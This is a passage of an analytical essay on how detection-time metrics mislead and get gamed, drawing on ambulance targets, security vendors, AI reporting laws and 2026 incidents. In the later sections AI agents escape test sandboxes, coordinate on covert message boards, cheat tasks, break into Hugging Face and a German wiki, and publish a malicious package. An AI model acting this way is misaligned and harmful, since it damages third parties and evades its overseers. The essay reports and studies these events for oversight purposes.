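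Theodoro then added a third source that the outage couldn't affect, a record of the system's final state, including changed data and sent messages. With it, the interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, and counting all of them as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%.

The result is encouraging, but the method can fail without warning. In one simulation, the logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that left no trace in the final state of the system. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, and it was barely wider than before. The estimates were also worse when an agent could run a script containing many actions and the logs recorded the script as a single entry. Theodoro concludes that a company has to check the design of its logging, because the problem won't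 show in the estimate.

An independent source is therefore more useful to a company looking for misbehaviour by its agents than another copy of the same log. The freight company could compare its agent's log with the payroll database's record of who opened it. The final state of the database would be less useful here, since an agent that only reads salaries doesn't change anything.

A capture-recapture estimate also doesn't measure how long the unseen incidents lasted, so it can show that an average covers only about 58% of incidents but can't correct the average.

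### When trends are still usable

A biased figure can still measure change if the bias stays about the same. If a company misses the same kinds of incident every year, and its mean detection time for the rest falls from 20 days to 10, it has probably become faster at finding the incidents it does detect.

Steady growth in incidents doesn't make a trend misleading either. If incidents double every year and the true mean falls from 183 days to 91, the mean of current detections falls from 136 days to about 78, which slightly understates the improvement but shows the right direction. A change in the growth rate, however, can create a false trend. If a company's incidents begin to double every year after years of stability, its measured mean will drift from 183 days towards 136 even though detection hasn't improved.

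The same goes for log retention, how investigators date the start of an incident, and how hard anyone looks for old incidents. A company that is serious about improving its oversight is likely to change all of these, so its trend in detection times may be least reliable in the years when its oversight improves the most.

The median detection time in *M-Trends* fell from 416 days in 2011 to 14 in 2025. If detection times are exponential, incidents would have had to double about every two weeks for growth alone to produce that fall, so growth clearly didn't cause most of it. The fall could still reflect a change in the kinds of intrusions that went undetected.

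Charniga and colleagues recommend grouping cases by when they started and then correcting for truncation. A company with few incidents can use a simpler method and give every group the same amount of time. The freight company, for example, could wait until the end of March to compare incidents that began in the first and fourth quarters of the previous year, counting only those found within 90 days of starting. If it compared them at the end of December, the first-quarter incidents would have had up to a year to be found and the fourth-quarter ones at most three months.

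This removes the unfair advantage of recent incidents, but the mean can still mislead. If better monitoring finds an incident after 80 days that would otherwise have taken 120, it adds a slow case to the 90-day group and raises the mean. The company should also report how many incidents it found within the 90 days. A higher number could mean better detection or more incidents, but better detection is the more likely explanation if staff also find a larger share of planted tests.

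It also makes sense to list separately the incidents found by retrospective search, which is a later review of old records for missed incidents. If the second organisation found its 30 hard intrusions that way, it could report a mean of 10 days for the 60 intrusions found by routine monitoring, and separately report 30 more found by a search after 100 days. Readers comparing this with the first organisation's mean of 10 days for 60 intrusions would not conclude that the second organisation was slower at detection.

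## How organisations change the figures when they are judged by them

Survivorship bias and lost logs distort detection times even when everyone reports honestly. A security team whose budget or bonuses depend on those times also has a reason to improve the numbers, and it usually calculates them itself.

Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who analysed why the UK government's money supply targets had failed to control inflation in the 1980s. In *Monetary Theory and Practice* (1984), he wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) explains that this happens because people change their conduct when they know that someone will use their data to control them.

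A blog post on security metrics by WWT, a technology consultancy, quotes the better-known version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." This later paraphrase goes further than Goodhart, whose claim was about a relationship seen in past data. Short detection times may have gone together with good oversight while nobody was rewarded for them. Once staff are rewarded for short times, they will look for ways to achieve them that don't require better oversight. The relationship will then weaken, and how much depends on how easy those ways are.

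### Four ways to shorten a detection time

The freight company's payroll incident took 12 days to detect, from the agent's entry into the database on 4 March to the analyst's recognition of it on 16 March. A manager who wanted a better number would have several options:

- Move the start of the clock, for example to 9 March, when the agent exposed the salary records.
- Move the end, for example to the unread alert of 11 March. With both changes, detection took 2 days instead of 12.
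- Reclassify the incident. The manager could file it as a configuration error, which removes it from the average. If the company's five other incidents took 3 days each, the mean falls from 4.5 days to 3.
- Look less hard for old incidents. If the company cancels its yearly search of old logs, it stops finding the cases that would have added hundreds of days.

Some of these choices are defensible. An organisation could reasonably date the incident from 9 March if it dates every incident that way and chose that rule before seeing the results. Cancelling the search is the hardest to criticise, because nobody has to write down anything false. It may even be an ordinary budget cut, and an outsider would have trouble telling the difference.

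### Ambulance response times in England

The best-documented case of a gamed response time comes from English ambulance services. From 1996, their target was to reach 75% of "category A" calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within 8 minutes. Most services missed it for years. In 2002 the government made the target a key part of the services' published "star ratings", which ran from zero to three. The chief executive of a service rated zero could lose their job.

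The number of ambulance services whose reported times met the target rose from three of 32 in 2000–01 to 26 of 31 in 2004–05, according to *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009).

Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, a health watchdog, found that staff at one service had been "correcting" response times of more than 8 minutes to less than 8. They then examined the times recorded by every service in England. If nobody alters the times, the number of responses should fall gradually as the minutes pass, with some random variation. In about a third of services, the number dropped suddenly at 8 minutes, and in the worst cases it spiked just before the drop.

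To check that these breaks weren't due to chance, the inspectors used the trend in the number of calls between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. In most of the services where they judged the break significant, the actual number was outside the range that chance would normally explain. One service had an innocent spike at every whole minute, because its staff were rounding.

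Ambulance services used most of the freight manager's other options too. In 2006, after a tip-off from whistle-blowers, a government audit found that six of 31 services had failed to record times accurately. Some hadn't started the clock as soon as the emergency call came in. Others had changed the urgency of a call afterwards to suit the time the ambulance had taken. Reclassifying calls was easy because the rules let each service decide what counted as category A. The share of emergency calls in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50% across services.

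Being caught did not always stop organisations from changing their figures. Control room staff at the Wiltshire service changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006, up to three years after inspectors had identified the service as one of the worst offenders.

Bevan and Hamblin conclude that much of the improvement was genuine. The inspectors estimated that the most dramatic corrections had raised a service's performance by at most 6%, while performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999. The conclusion seems right, but the 6% covers only rewritten times, not late starts or reclassified calls, which are harder to see in the data. The changes some services made are better evidence. Essex, for example, changed how it deployed staff and bought new vehicles.

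Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland had the same target without the star ratings, and on average they reached fewer than 60% of category A calls in time. Bevan and Hamblin take this as evidence that a measure needs consequences to have any effect. But the comparison relies on reported times, and English services had the most reason to embellish theirs.

Services also moved their effort to where the target applied. There was no 8-minute target for less urgent calls, and response times for those hardly improved. Staff alleged that some services had moved ambulances from the countryside into towns, where they could reach more calls in time. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that in later years services sent extra vehicles to the same call to be sure of meeting the target, and that a quarter of all vehicles sent out were stood down before they arrived.

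None of this involves a false record, so an audit of the times wouldn't reveal it. A company that judges its security team on how fast it notices deleted databases should similarly expect the team to put its best monitors on the databases, and agents that copy passwords may go unnoticed for longer than before.

### The four-hour target in emergency departments

A target can do a lot of good even when organisations game it. From 2004, English emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer nearly all patients within four hours of arrival. Hospitals distorted this figure as well. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them in time, and others brought in extra staff while the government was measuring waits. Bevan and Hood report that the official share of patients dealt with within four hours was 96% in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients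 in an independent survey said they had been dealt with in that time.

In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) studied how the target affected patients' health. They had no data from before it began, and it applied throughout England, so they had to estimate what would have happened without it. They used records of 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013, which show a large spike in departures just before four hours. They assumed that the target didn't affect waits of under 3 hours or more than 6 hours and 40 minutes, fitted a smooth curve to those, and used it to estimate how many patients would otherwise have waited each length of time in between. They then applied a similar method to treatment and deaths, adjusting for the target's effect on which patients left before four hours.

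Among the patients it affected, the target shortened waits by 21 minutes and reduced deaths within 30 days by 14%. The version published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), gives the same two figures. After a year, the reduction in deaths had shrunk to about 3%.

Doctors did distort their decisions to meet the target. They became about 12% more likely to admit a patient to a ward, but the extra admissions didn't noticeably increase treatment there. Many were apparently made just to stop the clock. Total treatment costs rose by about 5%. But outright falsification seems to have been rare. If staff had invented many of the times, some final digits would have been suspiciously common, and fewer than 1% of records looked wrong on that test.

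The shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, probably saved the lives. Deaths fell most for the diagnoses where waits had fallen most. The target led to fewer extra admissions when wards were crowded, but its effect on deaths was much the same.

These findings depend on the patients whom doctors hurried through being similar to those who stayed past four hours. The hurried patients were similar in age but had a slightly worse medical history, which Gruber and colleagues argue would, if anything, make their estimate of lives saved too low. They also estimate only the effect of the incentive, given the staff and computer systems that hospitals had acquired by then, and not the effect of introducing the whole policy.

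The study supports setting targets for security teams but gives little reason to trust the results. If delay causes harm, pressure to be quick can reduce the harm even while people distort the figures. A director might therefore be right to demand faster detection, even if the faster times reported afterwards don't show that the team is better than a competitor's.

Time targets are probably riskier in security than in medicine, because an incident that a security team doesn't look for may never enter the figures. A hospital, by contrast, knows about its patients, including the ones in the ambulances outside, and they complain if nobody sees them.

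### What security suppliers mean by time to detect

Companies that sell security products advertise their detection times but define them differently. Contrast Security's *Metrics That Actually Matter* measures from when the software creates an alert to when an analyst opens it. It describes a time of less than 15 minutes as a sign of a mature team. By this definition, the freight company took 5 days to detect the payroll incident. The 7 days before the alert don't count, so a slower monitor would not make the figure worse.

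A company could also easily satisfy this definition without any oversight. It could have an AI agent open every alert the moment it arrives, which would cut the time to seconds whether or not the agent did anything useful next.

J'Yah Marshall of ReliaQuest, another security company, measures from the first observable suspicious event until the alert. That gives 7 days for the payroll incident, or 9 if copying the password counts as suspicious. It excludes the time the alert then spent unread. In *Your Security Vendor May Not Be Telling You the Truth*, Marshall accuses other suppliers of measuring only from when they have finished processing the logs. If a log entry arrives at 10:00 and processing finishes at 10:45, they leave out those 45 minutes. Marshall says they do this to make their numbers look better, but names no supplier and gives no evidence of motive. ReliaQuest sells a product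 that detects threats before the logs have been processed.

WWT shows that an incident's start time can be unclear even to someone with nothing to gain from the choice. Suppose a malicious email arrives at 10 p.m., an employee opens the attachment at 10 the next morning, and security software detects it two minutes later. Detection took 2 minutes if counted from the opening of the attachment, or just over 12 hours if counted from the email's arrival. WWT prefers 2 minutes, because the attacker controlled nothing while the email sat unread. It adds that nobody can determine the start time until the investigation is over, so a live dashboard mostly shows how long alerts take to reach the team.

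Contrast Security advises its customers to compare their times with those from their previous quarter and to ignore industry benchmarks. Ignoring the benchmarks is sound advice because the definitions vary so much.

### How suppliers advertised one test

In 2024 the American non-profit MITRE ran a test that removed most of this freedom. Its subsidiary MITRE Engenuity imitated attacks by a Chinese espionage group and a ransomware gang on systems that 11 security suppliers were watching (MITRE, 2024). The suppliers didn't know which attackers to expect, and the rules barred them from blocking anything. MITRE staged the attacks, so it knew exactly when each step happened.

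MITRE stopped timing at the first relevant email the supplier sent to the customer. Palo Alto Networks (2024), one of the participants, explained that MITRE chose email timestamps because nobody can alter them afterwards. An alert on the supplier's own screen therefore doesn't count until the supplier emails the customer about it.

MITRE didn't rank the participants, but they made their own comparisons. CrowdStrike (2024) announced a record of 4 minutes, "six to 11 times faster than competitive vendors". Bitdefender (2024) took 24 minutes, and SentinelOne took 47.

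| Participant | Mean time to detect, as MITRE measured it | What else it advertised |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 4 minutes | Reported 42 of the 43 attack techniques |
| Bitdefender | 24 minutes | Few alerts, and the highest share of useful ones |
| SentinelOne | 47 minutes | 3.3 minutes by its own definition |
| Palo Alto Networks | Figure not advertised | Twice as fast as the average, with only 37 emails |

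SentinelOne's two numbers come from the same test. The company defines time to detect as the time until its technology notifies one of its own analysts, and it calls the rest of the 47 minutes "escalation". Reporting the two separately is defensible, since the analysts spent the escalation time investigating. But the 3.3 minutes is SentinelOne's own assessment and covers only the major steps that the company detected.

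The slower participants also argued that speed can be a bad sign. SentinelOne warned that extremely low times suggest that nobody analysed the alerts, and Bitdefender said they often came with many alerts. Both companies had an obvious interest in criticising the measure, but the weakness is real, because only the first relevant email stops the clock and a supplier could therefore do well on speed by emailing the customer about everything. Palo Alto Networks said some competitors had sent more than 300 emails. CrowdStrike, which had less to fear from the comparison, made the opposite point in another post, that speed is of little use if threats are missed.

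Matt Holland, the head of a smaller participant called Field Effect, wrote in *Recovering from a MITRE hangover* (2024) that some participants "clearly manipulate MITRE data to suit their marketing messages". He also credited CrowdStrike with the highest share of useful alerts, a distinction Bitdefender had claimed for itself.

The evidence of deliberate gaming is weaker in security than in the ambulance case. Marshall and Holland compete with the companies they criticise, and neither shows that anyone altered a time. Holland objects to how suppliers presented the results. Different definitions don't prove dishonesty, because a supplier may just be measuring what its product does. There is still good reason to expect gaming, because security teams have the same motive as the ambulance services and vaguer rules.

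Large companies could check for signs that recorded response times have been changed to meet a target. If a security team has to respond to its most urgent alerts within 30 minutes, an auditor could plot its recorded times and look for a spike at 29 minutes. The ambulance inspectors needed little more than that. A company with only a dozen incidents a year, like the freight company, would have too few times to plot.

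### Legal deadlines that start when a company knows

New laws require AI developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. The deadline generally runs from when the developer knows about the incident, not from when it happens.

| Law | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
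| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer learns of a critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | No fixed starting point | "Without undue delay" |

The two state laws apply to developers of the most capable models. The EU's "high-risk" category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so probably none of the four rows would apply to an agent that matches invoices.

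Starting the 15 days at the incident itself would be unfair, because a company can't report an incident it doesn't know about. It would probably also be counterproductive, because a company that discovered a seven-month-old incident would already have broken the law and might decide not to report it.

But a reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident gives the company a reason not to look. Suppose two developers each have an undiscovered incident from January. One searches its records, finds the incident in August, must report it within days, and faces bad publicity. The other doesn't search, so it saves the money and has no duty to report. Anthropic found an incident from January in a search of about 481 million transcripts, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* called Anthropic's report "a detailed account of how expensive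 knowing is".

The deadline also depends on when a company counts as knowing about an incident. Suppose the freight company had to report the payroll incident within 72 hours of knowing about it. The deadline would be 14 March if it knew when the monitor raised the alert on 11 March, but 19 March if it knew only when the analyst read the alert on 16 March. The unread alert would have given it five extra days. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 tried to address this by also starting the clock once a developer had learned enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. That stops a company from delaying the deadline by putting off its conclusion, but it doesn't help if nobody has learned any facts.

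To some extent, other duties in the same laws counteract the incentive not to look:

- The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, and requires organisations that use the systems to monitor them. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have to keep track of serious incidents and document them.
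- SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and it can fine them for not following it. It also protects whistle-blowers, who exposed the ambulance services.
- The RAISE Act likewise requires large developers to publish a safety framework.

The EU's duty to monitor is the strongest of these, because it applies whether or not anyone suspects an incident. A duty to follow a published framework is only as demanding as the framework, which the developer writes. If the developer never promised to search its old transcripts, it doesn't breach that duty by not searching them. None of these laws specifies how much a company has to search or how far back.

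Meeting a reporting deadline is very weak evidence of good oversight, because a developer could report every incident on time and still take a year to find each one. Regulators would learn more if every report also gave the date the incident began, how the developer established that date, and whether the developer or someone else found the incident.

### Making the figures harder to change

Bevan and Hamblin argue that if nobody has a reason to game a measure, probably nobody takes it seriously, and it won't improve anything. They think organisations should be kept under pressure, but in a system designed from the start to prevent gaming, which the English government failed to build.

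The easiest way for the freight company to protect its figures is to write down what starts the clock, what stops it and what counts as an incident. It should recalculate earlier years whenever it changes any of these definitions. It should also follow MITRE in using timestamps that the people being judged can't edit, such as the time of the analyst's first message to the payroll manager.

Definitions don't help if nobody checks that people follow them. Bevan and Hood describe an "audit hole" in the English health service, where no one systematically checked the data behind the ratings, even though much of it came from the organisations being rated. They suspect that the government didn't check closely because it wanted good news too. A company's directors may likewise want to see detection times fall, which is a reason to use an outside auditor.

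Auditors who spot-checked waiting lists at 41 hospital organisations in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Most of the errors may therefore have been unintentional, but unintentional errors can mislead a director as badly as deliberate ones.

An audit doesn't have to be large. Suppose the freight company's security team closed 200 alerts last year as "not an incident", and 10 of them were incidents. An auditor who rereads 30 of the 200, chosen at random, has about an 81% chance of finding at least one of the 10. If the auditor rereads only 10 alerts, the chance is about 41%. Bevan and Hood also recommend keeping some uncertainty about what the auditors will check, so that nobody can prepare for the audit as the emergency departments did.

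The remaining protection is to report a second figure that gets worse when someone games the first. Bevan and Hamblin suggest publishing ambulance response times alongside the number of cardiac arrest patients whose circulation is restored. If ambulances really are arriving sooner, more patients should survive long enough to have their circulation restored. WWT recommends pairing the time to detect with an analysis of what the team missed when testers imitated an attack.

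| Way of shortening the time | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Starting the clock late | An auditor dates a sample of incidents again from the original logs |
| Stopping the clock early | The gap between the first alert and the first message to the people affected |
| Reclassifying incidents | A random check of the alerts that the team dismissed |
| Not looking for old incidents | The number of old incidents found each year, and the hours spent searching |
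| Raising an alert about everything | The number of false alarms |

If someone outside the team chooses the tests, the most useful second figure is the share of planted tests the team catches, because the team can't improve it by searching less or reclassifying what it finds.

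## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about detection times

In the summer of 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents they were testing had accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Their accounts include enough dates to calculate detection times and check whether those times would have alerted anyone to weak oversight. OpenAI's detection time ranges from 1 to 69 days, depending on which dates are used.

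### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit security flaws. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards that its public products have, to measure the most the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat.

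OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

- 12 May: during a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal service that supplies software packages. Others find it and reply, and the service becomes an unauthorised message board.
- About 26 May: an internal team sees an agent using the message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI mentions no response.
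- 26 June: agents gain administrator access to the package service.
- 27 June: a security monitor raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run and find the message board. On-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the run.
- 4 July: the agents' heavy use of the service makes it crash.
- 5 and 6 July: responders investigate the outage, discover the administrator-level compromise and replace the service with a rebuilt one.
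- 7 July: the tests resume.
- 8 July: agents reach the internet and start a new message board.
- 11 to 13 July: agents break into Hugging Face and copy private data and code.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible.
- 17 July: OpenAI, which is a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its data.
- 19 July: a security monitor raises an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI. Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs.
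- 20 July: OpenAI recognises that its own agents probably broke into Hugging Face.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, counts about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main July message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. Despite this conspicuous activity, OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

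### Four detection times for one case

OpenAI's dates support at least four different detection times. The last column compares them with Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days for 2025.

| Start | Detection | Time to detect | What a board would probably conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June, administrator access | 27 June, security alert | 1 day | Detection is excellent |
| 8 July, internet access | 19 July, security alert | 11 days | Detection is slightly better than average |
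| 12 May, first message | About 26 May, an internal team notices | 14 days | Detection is average |
| 12 May, first message | 20 July, OpenAI recognises its agents' role | 69 days | Something is badly wrong |

At the end of June, the board could have seen the 1-day detection figure, or possibly no figure at all. According to OpenAI's timeline, responders didn't open a security incident until 5 July, so the June alert may never have entered the statistics. The alert came quickly, and responders traced it to the right test. But they let the run continue and didn't find evidence of the administrator access until 5 July, nine days after the agents had gained it. A board would have learned far more from asking what staff did about the alert than from asking how soon it came.

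The discovery on 5 July was also partly luck, because responders were investigating an outage that the agents had caused by overloading the service. Agents that used the service less might have kept their access for longer, just as intruders who never send a ransom note tend to stay hidden.

The 14-day figure depends on whether the team that noticed the message board in May counts as responsible for acting on it. OpenAI doesn't name the team, but says that in early July, about six weeks later, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents weren't aware of the message board or its significance. If detection means recognition by someone whose job is to act, it probably shouldn't be dated to 26 May. A company could easily use that date anyway, because an employee had seen the problem.

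The 11-day figure runs until an alert on 19 July about the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI did not connect that attack with Hugging Face until the next day. Without the attack, OpenAI would not have received that alert. It would probably have learned of the connection eventually, because Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating, but nobody knows when.

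The longest figure fits best with what OpenAI later admitted, which was that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It covers the team's observation in May, the alert in June and the outage in July, none of which led OpenAI to stop its agents communicating for good. But it treats everything from May to July as a single incident. The company could instead count three:

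- the message board, noticed after 14 days
- the administrator access, discovered after 9 days
- the July internet access and intrusion, recognised after 12 days

For judging oversight, 69 days seems a fairer figure than the mean of about 12 days that results from splitting the May and July events, because the model that did most of the damage in July had trained while agents were using the earlier message board. It is roughly how long OpenAI took to understand that its agents were working together in ways it hadn't allowed, and what that could lead to. There is still a case for splitting the events, because responders had replaced the package service in between, and OpenAI has no evidence that some of the agents' activity in May was connected to the July intrusion.

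Even the 69-day figure may be too low. On 8 May an agent without internet access tried to get around the restriction and failed. That attempt was unauthorised activity, and counting from it gives 73 days. OpenAI's investigators also found that agents had written a file to the package service on 20 April, which would give 91 days. Writing one file is not obviously harmful, so 20 April is a weaker starting point.

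Nobody could have calculated the 69-day figure until 20 July, and by then OpenAI already knew it had a serious problem. The figure therefore describes the failure reasonably well but couldn't have served as a warning.

### Who noticed first

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The alert on 19 July was internal, but Hugging Face had published its account of the intrusion three days before. Simon Willison (2026) based his chronology, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, on a talk by OpenAI staff. He noted that OpenAI realised what had happened only after it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

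The case is therefore hard to classify by detection source. OpenAI noticed a problem on its own network but needed Hugging Face's help to recognise that its agents had attacked another company. Recording the case as "found internally" would give OpenAI's monitoring too much credit. Recording separately who raised the alert and who recognised the harm would be more accurate.

Hugging Face was quicker than OpenAI. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, the company says it detected the intrusion "earlier this week". That presumably means no earlier than Monday 13 July, between two and five days after agents first got into its systems. An AI model that sorts security signals helped find the intrusion. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The intrusion took place largely over a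 weekend, so an earlier signal may have waited until Monday.

Its start date is also debatable. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions. The reconstruction begins on 9 July, two days before the agents first got into Hugging Face's own systems, because it includes their preparations elsewhere.

This doesn't mean that Hugging Face has the better security team. The agents were stealing from its servers, which is the kind of thing a security team looks for. OpenAI's responders had to notice that agents assigned to exploit security flaws were exploiting the wrong ones. On the other hand, OpenAI had records of the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, while Hugging Face had to work out the attack from the outside.

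### Anthropic's searches of its own records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during an exercise that should have been cut off from the internet. A configuration mistake had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the company that built the exercises had noticed.

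The incidents involved six runs, about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. Anthropic hasn't published their exact dates, but an incident from April took between 85 and 114 days to detect. On 22 July, Anthropic's board would have seen no such incidents and no detection time.

Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and the first two it reached had not detected anything either. In one incident, Claude published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry from which programmers install code. PyPI's automated security removed the package after about an hour, long before Anthropic knew it existed, but 15 real systems had already run it. Removing a malicious package is much easier than discovering that an AI agent published it and then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems.

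Anthropic's search missed a fourth incident, from January. It had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, which are records of what a model reasoned and did during a run, and the agents overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access, where the incident occurred. Anthropic's later assessment says that staff discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR to examine.

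Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts from training and many kinds of tests. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those.

| Search | Transcripts covered | New incidents | Longest detection time so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 23 July | No dedicated search | None | None |
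| From 23 July | 141,006 | Three | 85 to 114 days |
| August | The overlooked set | One | 182 to 242 days |
| The widest search | About 481 million | None of similar or worse severity | Unchanged |

The January incident must have lengthened Anthropic's mean detection time considerably. The three incidents found in July all began in April or later, so none of them took more than 114 days to detect. The January incident took at least 182. Adding it therefore raised the mean by at least:

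(182 − 114) ÷ 4 = 17 days

Anthropic's oversight hadn't become any worse between July and August. It had looked harder. Right truncation also shortens the recorded times for recent incidents.

The widest search also worked as a rough test of itself, because it found the four known incidents again. That is reassuring, but four successes don't prove much. The calculation used earlier for planted tests gives the highest plausible miss rate, p:

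(1 − p)^4 = 0.05, so p ≈ 53%

A search that misses half of all such incidents could plausibly have found these four. The miss rate may be higher for unfamiliar incidents, because Anthropic already knew what the four looked like when it designed the search. The initial scan would also have missed misbehaviour that showed no sign of involving the internet, such as an agent opening a forbidden database inside the company.

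OpenAI also searched for other cases, and by 28 July it had found that agents in other tests had used a few exposed accounts on outside services. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some investigators had wanted to look more widely and had met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers (Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). OpenAI said it was false that its legal team had discouraged investigation.

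### Detection and disclosure of the German wiki incident

Seetharaman and Satter's article was mainly about another case, in which OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, and used it to share ways of cheating on tasks and getting around restrictions. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found more than 15,000 edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had already known for weeks. The company confirmed the incident on 5 September, the day after Reuters published the story.

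Outsiders can calculate several intervals from a summary of the researchers' findings by Willison, in which the agents began posting on the wiki on 24 May:

- 9 days until 2 June, when a human moderator noticed the posts and began clearing them up as spam.
- 29 days until 22 June, when the activity stopped, apart from a flurry in early July. Willison presumes that OpenAI had shut the agents down.
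- 104 days until 5 September, when OpenAI acknowledged the incident publicly.

None of these shows how long OpenAI took to detect the incident. The moderator didn't work for OpenAI and had no reason to suspect that the spam came from OpenAI's agents. The stop on 22 June would show detection only if OpenAI stopped the agents because of what they were doing, and the training run may have just ended. The 104 days include however long OpenAI knew about the incident before disclosing it.

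OpenAI could fill the gap by saying when it found out. Satter asked what the company had known and why it had waited until after the Reuters story, and got no immediate reply. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) treats the case as a failure of monitoring. That may be right, but if officials knew weeks before the story, OpenAI must have found the activity or learned of it somehow. A monitor could have flagged it in June, or a search of old records could have found it after the Hugging Face intrusion. These would imply very different levels of oversight, even though the public learned of the incident on the same day.

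A long gap between an incident and its announcement can mean that the company noticed the incident late, or that it noticed quickly and hid it. An outsider who knows only the two dates can't tell which happened. Legal deadlines may not have helped much here. OpenAI has signed an EU code of practice that sets reporting deadlines, but not for this kind of event, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents.

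The start date may also move again. Slade Byrd told Fortune (2026) that new findings pointed to agent activity before and after the period in the original report. Volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by 10 September, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of those finds were small, much of the evidence lacked independent confirmation, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. If some of the earlier activity turns out to be OpenAI's, the time to detect will grow even though nothing new has happened.

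### A quicker detection in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) took about three days to detect similar behaviour. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026), and the attempts did no known harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July. The institute had published its findings by 5 August.

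The models were Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had also published the malicious package on PyPI, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the Hugging Face intrusion. AISI does not necessarily oversee these models better than the companies that made them.

But AISI had an easier job. Agents misbehaved in 10 of the 122 runs it was watching, or about 8%, compared with about 0.004% in Anthropic's July search. AISI's incident also began four days after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident, when anyone running such tests had good reason to check their network traffic. Three days is a good result, but it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's three months or more.

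### What a handful of cases can support

The long detection times are the best support for treating speed as a sign of capability. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring considerably, and Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring its tests in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner. Neither company's record includes an incident that went undetected for months despite good monitoring of the agents involved. So a detection time of several months seems like decent evidence of a gap in oversight, at least for the kind of agent involved.

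Short detection times are much weaker evidence about the quality of oversight. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitor flagged suspicious activity about a day after the agents had gained administrator access. That was faster than any detection by Hugging Face or AISI, but the worst of the damage came afterwards.

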